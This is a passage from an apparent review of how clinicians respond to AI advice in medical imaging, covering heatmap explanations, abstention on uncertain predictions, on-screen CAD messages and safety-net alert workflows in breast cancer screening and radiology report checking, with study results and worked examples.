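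Showing similar cases also worked poorly in the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues. Raters took an average of 16.5 seconds when shown similar cases, compared with 4.6 seconds when shown probabilities, and were no more accurate than on their own. They looked at fewer of the similar images over time. A single probability of malignancy did not help either, probably because the raters had to choose among seven diagnoses and could not tell from the number which was likely.

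### Why heatmaps helped in one experiment and not in another

The six radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found no such protection in a larger experiment. In that experiment, 92 radiologists were asked to give each breast in 15 mammograms a BI-RADS category. They could click a button to see a suggestion from a supposed AI, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right on 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

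One group had only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and margin of a mass. The three groups made similar errors. Four more groups had all the explanations, and three of them first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. The videos made no significant difference.

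The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion. They looked at the attribute charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

The two experiments may disagree because their heatmaps were made differently. Pesapane's came from software and may have contradicted the altered advice. In Rezazade Mehrizi's larger experiment, a senior radiologist drew each map by hand around the area most likely to look diseased. If a mass should be rated BI-RADS 4 and the AI suggests 3, such a map highlights the same mass whichever rating is shown, so it does not expose the error. The size of the AI's errors does not explain the disagreement, because Pesapane's team shifted categories by one step and Rezazade Mehrizi's team did the same in six of its eight wrong suggestions.

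The order of the sessions probably matters too. Pesapane's readers had heatmaps only in their last session, as Bernstein's chest X-ray readers had boxes only in theirs. The larger experiment assigned heatmaps to readers at random, and no reader saw a mammogram twice. The effect also appears smaller in Pesapane's adjusted statistical model, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, than in the raw percentages. The model's odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, but the observed rate fell to 17.8%.

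The larger experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since its seven groups, if equal in size, had only about 13 radiologists each. But 13 radiologists would make 104 decisions on wrong suggestions, so if the errors had been halved, the experiment would probably have detected it. Heatmaps may also help breast specialists like those in Pesapane's study more, since over half of the radiologists in the larger experiment read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

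### Errors that an explanation can expose

A heatmap is most useful when the AI has based its result on the wrong part of the image. If the AI reports a cancer and the red area lies over a surgical clip, the radiologist can dismiss the result at once. The heatmap helps much less when the AI has found the right mass but misclassified it. In the BI-RADS 4 study, the heatmaps mostly coloured the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on features of the lesion itself and found the maps unintuitive.

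*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit when radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but not faults in how the AI worked out the stage from those lesions. They most trusted the explanation that followed clinical reasoning more closely, though it took more mental effort to use.

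Missed disease is the hardest error to expose because there is nothing to put a box around. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with AI. They wrongly followed the AI in 15.6% of trials when their answers were compared with the original labels, but in only 7.8% when compared with the judgement of independent radiologists. In all of the trials in that 7.8%, the AI had missed something.

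### Explanations that raise confidence without accuracy

Four of seven medical imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found that explanations increased trust. But more trust helps patients only when the AI is right. In a non-medical experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, and the explanation's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

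The form of a written explanation can also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format radiologists know well. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because radiologists could compare the steps with the image.

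AI can also make clinicians worse at judging when they are likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists looked for early tooth decay. Without AI, all three groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With AI, they became more confident in both, and the gap narrowed for the students and general dentists. A display of the AI's confidence relies on clinicians weighing it against their own, which is harder to do well once the AI has made them more confident in their wrong answers.

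## Withholding uncertain or negative AI results

An AI answer can mislead a clinician even when it is marked "70% confident". The software could instead give no prediction when the AI's confidence is too low, which is called abstention. The clinician then decides those cases alone and gets the AI's help on the rest.

Many products already withhold negative results more simply, by marking suspicious areas and showing nothing when they find none. With either design, the clinician sometimes sees no result, and her errors depend partly on what she takes that to mean.

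### Coverage and error rate

For an AI that abstains on some cases, coverage is the share of cases for which it gives a prediction, and the selective error rate is the share of those predictions that are wrong. Designers trade coverage against accuracy by setting a confidence threshold below which the AI gives no prediction.

Suppose an AI with calibrated confidence reads 1,000 cases. It is 98% confident on 400 of them, so it gets 8 of those wrong. It is 90% confident on 300 (30 errors), 75% on 200 (50 errors) and 60% on 100 (40 errors).

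| Confidence bar | Coverage | Selective error rate | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 9.8% | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 70% | 5.4% | 90 | 210 |
| 95% | 40% | 2.0% | 120 | 480 |

As the confidence threshold for showing AI answers rises, more correct answers are hidden for each wrong one. A threshold of 70% hides 1.5 correct answers for every wrong one. Raising it from 80% to 95% hides nine more correct answers for every additional wrong one.

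*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI that judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1, and the software withheld the AI's answer when the score fell within a middle band, which was set to cover about 1% of photographs. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs for which its answer was kept, but on only 57.7% of those for which it was withheld, which is not much better than guessing.

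The rule picked out difficult photographs well but caught few of the AI's errors. It withheld about 1,300 of some 150,000 test photographs, and the AI was wrong on roughly 550 of those. About 3,300 other errors, six out of seven of the total, were above the confidence threshold and were not withheld.

Software can also use a second model to choose which results to withhold. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained "auditor" models to predict when another AI would be wrong or highly uncertain. They warn that such a system might hide results more often for some groups of patients than others.

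### Withholding compared with a low confidence level

Hiding a doubtful answer is not always better than showing it with a low confidence level. In the earlier worked example, the AI shows 95% confidence on 600 cases and 70% on 400. The AI could mislead the reader on 100 cases, 80 of them at the lower level, and correct her on 120. The table uses the same revision rates to compare showing every answer with withholding the 400 doubtful ones.

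| | All answers shown with confidence | Answers at 70% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's errors spread evenly | 50 helpful − 20 harmful = 30 | 40 helpful − 8 harmful = 32 |
| Reader's errors mostly where the AI is unsure | 40 helpful − 20 harmful = 20 | 20 helpful − 8 harmful = 12 |

Withholding prevents 12 harmful revisions in both rows. It also prevents 10 helpful revisions if the reader's errors are spread evenly across cases, or 20 if she tends to struggle on the same cases as the AI, which is the more likely situation. Hiding a group of answers raises accuracy only if those answers would have caused more harmful revisions than helpful ones.

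The calculation also assumes that when the AI's answer is withheld, a clinician will decide as she would without AI. She may decide differently, because she can infer something from the lack of an answer.

### What a reader can infer from silence

Suppose 1% of 10,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 women with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 healthy women. Of the 8,920 women it doesn't flag, 10 have cancer. An unflagged woman therefore has about a 0.11% chance of cancer, roughly a ninth of the average risk, but the unflagged group still includes 10% of the cancers.

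A radiologist who becomes a little less suspicious when the AI flags nothing is responding sensibly to real evidence. It is harder to judge how much weight to give that evidence on a case that already worries her. If she thinks a spot has a 30% chance of being cancer, and the AI is nine times as likely to leave a healthy case unmarked as it is to leave a cancer unmarked, the absence of a flag should lower her estimate to about 4.5%.

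But a sensitivity of 90% is an average over obvious and faint cancers. If the AI finds only half of the cancers as faint as this spot, a negative result is much weaker evidence, and her estimate should fall only to about 19%. A radiologist who applies the average to faint spots will dismiss too many cancers.

### "No finding" and "not sure"

When an AI abstains on uncertain cases, a blank screen can mean either that the AI examined the case and classified it as normal or that it was too uncertain to give a useful result. In the second case, the clinician should rely on her own reading.

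A different AI, reading for the same 10,000 women, might clear 8,900 of them, 5 of whom have cancer, and abstain on 200, 10 of whom have cancer. If the screen stays blank for both groups, a radiologist can learn only that about 0.16% of women with blank screens have cancer. Among the 200 uncertain cases, the rate is 5%, about 30 times higher. She would therefore look least closely at some of the women who most need a careful reading. A blank screen could also mean that the software failed to process the images, which gives no information about the patient.

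A separate label for uncertain cases would avoid this confusion. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a version that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at a radiology conference in December 2026. Their software sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain. It advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment in the uncertain zone.

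| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| Negative results that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

These gains are large enough to warrant caution. The three sensitivities match finding 37, 44 and 57 of 60 cancers, so the study may have been small. A third of unaided negative results were wrong, so cancer must have been far more common in the study than in screening. The team found no significant difference in specificity or in overall ability to tell cancers from healthy cases, which is odd if sensitivity really rose by 33 points. The results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the effect of the uncertain zone itself is unknown. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

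### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians behave the same when an AI prediction is withheld as when they have no AI. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine, and gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). Each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), some combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment.

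Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. Three of these six cases included at least one score that was probably wrong. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software replaced the doubtful scores with a message that the model "defers to you" and still showed the rest.

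The table covers only the predictions that the software withheld from the second group.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

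Withholding the wrong scores prevented almost all of the unneeded treatments those scores would have caused, but clinicians failed to give a needed treatment about as often when the AI abstained as when it was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, omitting a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

The evidence is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. The rise in omitted treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's prespecified main outcome, returned almost to its unaided level. Still, the results for both treatment and diagnosis shifted toward fewer false alarms and more misses.

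Clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the condition was absent. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having clinicians in this group confirm, before starting, that the AI might or might not have detected the condition and that they should make their own assessment. Another possible reason is that the visible scores drew attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia next to a blank for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for a second one.

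Clinicians who have used AI before may be less affected when it abstains. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, omitted treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had, omitted treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. The experiment was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

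The experiment's design favored withholding, because the researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses. Only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. Software that hides answers based on confidence can't make that check, and in the first table above, 70% of the answers hidden by an 80% threshold are correct. The clinicians in this experiment lost almost no good advice. On the predictions they were shown, which were mostly right, their treatment accuracy was 83%, compared with 76% without AI. A hospital using a confidence threshold would lose more of that benefit.

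Developers often use simulations to test AI that withholds uncertain predictions, but these can miss the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. Brown and colleagues simulated emergency clinicians using an AI that predicted intensive care, death or a return to hospital. The simulated clinicians changed their decision only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. They always accepted these warnings for some patients, such as elderly people or those with severe symptoms, and accepted a fifth of them for other patients. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, simulated clinicians using an AI that withheld uncertain predictions outperformed those working alone.

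In the simulation, a clinician who sees no prediction keeps her original decision, so the absence of a warning cannot falsely reassure her and make her miss something. Brown and colleagues present simulation as a first screen before trials with real clinicians, and say that the effect of concealed predictions on clinicians' trust and decisions needs more research.

### Telling people that the AI abstained

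The Serengeti experiment suggests that telling people the AI has abstained can also help. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 members of the public to judge 80 photographs on which the AI had abstained. For each photograph, the screen showed the AI's answer, a notice that it had abstained, both, or neither. The team chose the photographs so that the AI's answer was right on exactly half.

| Accuracy | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
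|---|---|---|
| Abstention not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Abstention mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the team's reported averages. People did best when they were told that the AI had abstained but not what its answer was. The researchers think the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long anyone looked.

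Seeing the AI's answer without a warning raised volunteers' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs where the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. At those rates, showing doubtful answers raises accuracy overall only if more than 63% of them are right. The Serengeti AI was right less often than that on the photographs where its answers were withheld. With a threshold of 80%, the AI in the first table would be right on more than 63% of the answers withheld, so withholding them would lower accuracy if clinicians responded as these volunteers did.

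Wrong AI answers lowered people's accuracy more than right ones raised it, because people also did worse on the photographs that the AI got wrong. Without seeing the AI's answer, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others. Many people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so seeing its answer could not improve theirs. On the photographs it got wrong, people were guessing, and its answer could easily sway them.

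The volunteers improved when they learned that the AI had abstained, whereas the clinicians omitted more treatments. What else was on the screen may explain the difference. In the Serengeti experiment, each photograph had one question, and the message applied to the whole photograph. The clinicians saw a message about one condition beside scores for the others, which could make the unscored condition seem less likely. They also rated cases with a withheld score as slightly harder than cases without AI, so they noticed the warning, but it did not make them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other images or for experts.

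Withholding some answers may also change how people respond to the answers they do see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on personal finance that compared an AI that advised on every decision with one that abstained on some of them, chosen at random. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the abstaining AI's advice, while those who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less of it. The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own judgement, and have to do this less often when the AI abstains.

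If this carried over to medicine, an AI that withholds uncertain advice could make specialists more willing to accept good advice, which they often reject. But specialists who become more receptive will also be more receptive to wrong advice that the AI is confident enough to show. The experiment could not measure this harm because all the advice in it was sound.

### Messages on every case or only on suspicious ones

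When an AI classifies a case as normal, the interface can display that result or display nothing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared these two options in four experiments with 152 untrained observers, each of whom took part in only one experiment. Observers judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The computer-aided detection (CAD) result appeared as a message beside the image, with no mark on the breast.

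| Experiment | Message when CAD suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

In every experiment, CAD flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy mammograms. That left 190 unflagged mammograms, 10 of which had a cancer. "Cancer Absent" in experiment 3 therefore gave the same information as no message in experiment 1, and perfectly logical observers would have responded to both in the same way.

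Observers missed more cancers when every mammogram had a message than when only suspicious ones did, and the gap between their misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider. When CAD had not flagged a mammogram, they were less willing to report a cancer if an on-screen message explicitly ruled one out. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this, reasoning that people search more thoroughly without a recommendation. False alarms did not differ between the experiments, so showing messages only on suspicious mammograms had no apparent drawback.

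The choice between "present" and "likely" is less clear. Observers missed the fewest cancers in experiment 1, which used the definite wording ("present") and showed messages only on suspicious cases, and Patterson and Kunar recommend this design for clinical testing. Across all four experiments, however, wording alone made no significant difference to the number of misses. Definite wording also widened the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers, which suggests that observers relied more on CAD. This reliance could do more harm than good if the AI misses many cancers.

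Also in Experiment 2, observers missed more cancers when the screen said "Cancer Likely" than when it said nothing, and nobody has explained why. Experiment 4 used the same words and mammograms and found no such effect, so the result may be a fluke. If it is, it exaggerates the disadvantage of "likely". None of the experiments included a session without CAD, so they can rank the four displays but cannot show whether observers who saw no message searched as well as they would have on their own.

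### Cancers that the AI misses with confidence

The Nottingham study by Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, included unaided reads. On cancers that the AI missed, readers' sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Inexperience does not explain the fall, since the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, though Hall notes that they had used AI little.

The AI in that study marked only regions with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. When it missed a cancer, the readers saw no mark on the tumour. Leaving out reassuring messages may reduce the harm from a missed cancer, as it did for Patterson and Kunar's observers, but does not eliminate it.

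Abstention would help with these cancers only if the AI gave them uncertain scores. A score of 45 might fall within an uncertain band, and the screen could then warn the reader. But a tumour scored at 3 gets the same kind of score as healthy tissue, so no confidence threshold would withhold the result. Withholding it would change nothing anyway, because the reader would see the same unmarked breast image.

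The study's choice of cases made the absence of an AI flag unusually misleading. Of the 20 examinations that the AI classified as negative, 14 were cancer cases, compared with only about one in 900 unflagged women in the screening example above. Readers who trusted the absence of a flag as much as the screening figure would justify were bound to do badly on this test set.

Even so, the Nottingham rates can illustrate the tradeoff. In the screening example, the AI misses 10 of the 100 cancers among 10,000 women. At those rates, a radiologist would find about seven of these 10 without the AI and about four with it. She would still find more cancers overall with the AI if its marks on the other 90 led her to at least four that she would otherwise have missed. Withholding the marks to protect her from the AI's errors could easily make her miss more cancers than it helps her find.

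Hall's article advises radiologists to search just as carefully when the AI marks nothing. This advice is sound but hard to follow for thousands of normal mammograms in a row. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, videos about AI's pitfalls had no significant effect on radiologists' errors.

According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham team would rather have manufacturers set the software's thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. The team also wants to avoid increasing the number of marks, since readers took 34 seconds over examinations with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. With a given AI, those two aims conflict. Lowering the threshold in the screening example might raise sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 80%. The AI would then leave 5 cancers unflagged instead of 10, but it would flag 1,980 healthy women instead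 of 990. Only 0.06% of unflagged women would have cancer, so a radiologist would have even more reason to trust the absence of a flag in the five cases where it was wrong.

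## AI as a check after the clinician has decided

In safety-net review, the software withholds the AI result until the clinician has made a decision, and shows it only if the two disagree. A read-first workflow, by contrast, shows her the AI result even when it agrees with her.

### From a finished decision to an alert

1. The clinician reads the case with no AI result on the screen, then enters a decision or signs a report.
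2. Software extracts her conclusion. In breast screening, this may be a click on "normal". In a hospital, it is usually free text, which a language-processing program has to turn into a list of findings.
3. The software compares her conclusion with the findings that the AI scored above a threshold.
4. If the two agree, nothing happens. If the AI reports something that she did not, the software sends an alert, usually with the suspicious area marked.
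5. A reviewer, who may be the same clinician or someone else, accepts or rejects the alert.
6. If the reviewer accepts it, the hospital recalls the patient or corrects the report.

Most of these systems check only negative decisions, which makes their effects lopsided:

| First decision and AI result | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician negative, AI negative | The miss stands, as it would without AI | Nothing changes |
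| Clinician negative, AI positive | The alert gives a second chance to find the disease | The alert takes up time and may lead to an unnecessary recall |
| Clinician positive | The finding stands, whatever the AI result | The false alarm stands, whatever the AI result |

Compared with the first decision, this design can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity. When the AI misses a cancer, the clinician's decision stands, which avoids the harm such misses caused in the Nottingham study. But this protection depends on how good the first decision is, and a clinician who expects an alert after missing something may search less carefully. The AI also cannot help clear healthy patients.

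Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, simulated a related arrangement with photographs of the retina. An AI and one specialist each judged a photograph, and a second specialist's judgement settled any disagreement. For age-related macular degeneration, this corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms, depending on which specialists took part, but only 3% to 30% of its misses. Most of the diseased eyes the AI missed also looked healthy to at least one of the two specialists. These specialists never saw the AI's answers, so reviewers who look at a marked image would probably accept more of the false alarms.

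### PRAIM: alerts in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either radiologist finds an examination suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

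In PRAIM, each of the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI or the usual software, so the study was not a randomised trial. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and the control group was the other 201,079.

The AI viewer sent an alert if the radiologist called an examination unsuspicious but its AI score was among roughly the highest 1.5%. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject the alert. The viewer also tagged about 60% of examinations as normal before anyone read them, which is a form of case division, so the overall results below reflect both features.

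| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |

After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in recalls could easily be due to chance.

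The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists could choose which software to use. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The control group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data so that the groups had a similar mix of readers and a similar share of examinations tagged as normal.

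The reweighting more than doubled the gain in detection and changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the comparison group's to slightly lower. The easier mix of cases in the AI group cannot explain its higher unadjusted recall rate, so the radiologists who used the AI most often would probably have recalled more women even without it. The detection gain persisted in the team's other analyses, but the claim that recalls did not rise depends heavily on the adjustment.

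The path from alerts to cancers does not depend on a comparison between the groups:

| Stage in the AI group | Examinations | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 | |
| AI score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw an alert after calling the examination unsuspicious | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
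| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists reviewed about 11 alerts for each cancer found. The alerts also led to 337 recalls of women in whom doctors found no cancer. Still, 38% of the recalls prompted by alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study.

Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may not be true of all of them, because an alert depended only on the decision of the radiologist who saw it, and the other radiologist may already have flagged the same examination. Also, 61 of the 204 (30%, compared with 19% of all cancers in the study) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and might never have caused harm.

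Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were for actual cancers. The team plans to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

### Alerts after two radiologists have cleared the woman

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI check used at four Hungarian screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. The AI then checked the examinations they had cleared. If it flagged one, another radiologist reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked and decided whether to recall the woman.

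| Phase | Screens | Alerts | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Alerts per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Extended pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Live use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Live use, stricter threshold (simulated) | 15,953 | 457 | 24 | 10 | 46 |

The extended pilot includes the months of the initial pilot, so some cancers are counted in both. In live use, the 11 extra cancers were in addition to 238 that the radiologists had found without AI, an increase of about 5%.

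Live use led to 37 recalls of women without cancer, compared with 9 in the extended pilot. One possible reason is that three radiologists reviewed each alert in the extended pilot, but only one did in live use. Even so, 23% of the extra recalls in live use led to a cancer diagnosis, slightly more than the 19% for ordinary recalls at these sites.

The simulation suggests that the threshold was too low. In live use, the stricter threshold would have avoided 729 reviews and 24 recalls but detected one fewer cancer.

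The two safety nets found similar numbers of cancers per 1,000 women screened, 0.8 in PRAIM and 0.7 in Hungary, but PRAIM needed about a tenth as many alerts per cancer. PRAIM's radiologists saw alerts on 0.9% of examinations, compared with 7.4% in live use in Hungary. PRAIM alerts could also appear when only one radiologist had cleared the woman, and more cancers remain to be found at that point than after two readings.

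In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) studied an American system that shows its AI result during that reading. If the radiologist does not recall a woman with a high AI score, the software sends the examination to a breast specialist. This happened in 16,763 of 208,891 examinations (8%). Cancers found rose from 4.6 per 1,000 in the months before the system arrived to 5.6 with it, and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

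That is about 207 extra cancers. Even if the second review found all of them, it took 81 reviews per extra cancer, and the AI result shown during the first reading probably accounts for some of them. Louis and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Employees of the companies that make the software helped write all three screening studies.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study of several workflows. The main workflow found 10.4% more cancers without more recalls. It could also save up to 31% of the reading work, so it did more than add a check to ordinary reading.

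### Thirty-six reviews for one cancer

Suppose radiologists read 10,000 screening examinations, find 60 cancers and miss 12. The AI sends 144 alerts on the examinations they cleared. Six are for missed cancers and 138 are for healthy women. A reviewer accepts four of the six and wrongly accepts ten of the 138.

**Reviews per recovered cancer = alerts ÷ (missed cancers × share flagged × share accepted) = 144 ÷ (12 × 1/2 × 2/3) = 36**

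Sensitivity rises from 83% to 89% (64 of 72 cancers), and ten healthy women come back for unnecessary tests. Eight cancers are still missed, six because the AI did not flag them and two because the reviewer rejected the alert. If each review takes a minute and a half, the check takes 3.6 hours of a radiologist's time, or 54 minutes per additional cancer detected.

Safety-net review takes more reviews to recover each cancer when clinicians miss fewer of them, so a high number of reviews per cancer does not necessarily mean that the AI is poor. If better radiologists had missed only six cancers, the same AI and reviewer would recover two of them from 141 alerts, or about 70 reviews per recovered cancer.

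### Checking signed reports

In hospitals, the software usually has to work from written reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) tested such a system on past chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, looking for several kinds of unreported finding, including lung nodules and pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) checked X-rays and CT scans at a British hospital trust. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) looked for unreported brain bleeds at an Australian trauma centre.

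Three further studies used CT scans. *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023) covers lung nodules on emergency scans. The other two concern detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* used heart scans, and *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* used scans of patients whose doctors already suspected an embolism.

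| What the software checked | Examinations | Alerts | Confirmed misses | Alerts per miss | Who judged the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several findings, Dutch chest X-rays | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 | Vendor's radiologist, then a hospital radiologist |
| Rib fractures, British chest X-rays | 9,864 | 36 | 2 | 18 | Two senior radiologists; a third settled disagreements |
| Lung nodules, British CT | 3,142 | 109 | 10 | 11 | The same three |
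| Embolism, British CT | 2,131 | 52 | 6 | 9 | The same three |
| Brain bleeds, Australian head CT | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 5 | One neuroradiologist |
| Embolism, heart CT | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 | Second reading of scan and report |
| Lung nodules, emergency CT | 19,246 | 50 | 34 | 1.5 | Second review of the scan |
| Embolism, CT for suspected embolism | 3,316 | about 62 | 60 | about 1 | Two readers, with adjudication if needed |

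The last row includes only scans with a positive AI result and a negative report. Two of the four missed brain bleeds had already cleared on later scans, so only two patients still needed contacting.

The range is wide partly because the disease was more common in some studies than in others. More than a fifth of the patients in the last row had an embolism, whereas the Dutch hospitals' radiologists had missed something important on only about one X-ray in 700. The studies also counted misses differently. Topff and colleagues counted only findings that could change a patient's treatment and outcome. The study in the last row counted all 60 missed clots, 46 of which were in the small subsegmental arteries.

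Many false alerts came from errors in interpreting reports rather than images. In the British study, 65 of the 109 nodule alerts arose because the language software failed to recognize the radiologist's wording, such as "lesions" or "pulmonary nodularity". In the Dutch study, 18% of a sample of reports behind the alerts used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease". Carey reports in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* that Northwell, an American hospital network, reduced its reliance on free text by requiring radiologists to fill in a yes/no field for embolism. Language software then compared the field with the report, and staff reviewed any mismatch.

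Software can also fail to send an alert if it wrongly classifies a report as mentioning a nodule, because it will then treat the AI's finding as a match. Even when the Dutch system classified a report correctly, it would not alert a radiologist who had described a cancer but called it benign, because both the radiologist and the AI had reported a nodule.

In the Dutch study, the vendor's radiologist reviewed 151 alerts for each confirmed miss, but spent only about three seconds on each alert on average, or less than eight minutes per confirmed miss. The radiologist dismissed 99% of the alerts, and nobody checked those dismissals, so the 35 confirmed misses are a minimum.

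### How quickly the correction arrives

A check after the clinician has decided protects the patient only if someone acts on the correction in time. In the study of emergency scans, the median time to a corrected report was 11 hours, and 20 of the 34 patients with a corrected report received instructions for new follow-up scans. Eleven hours is soon enough for a lung nodule but could be too late for a brain bleed. The Dutch, British and Australian checks used past examinations, so they cannot show how quickly an alert would arrive in practice. In Australia, the emergency department contacted the two patients with bleeds who had no follow-up scan, and neither had lasting harm.

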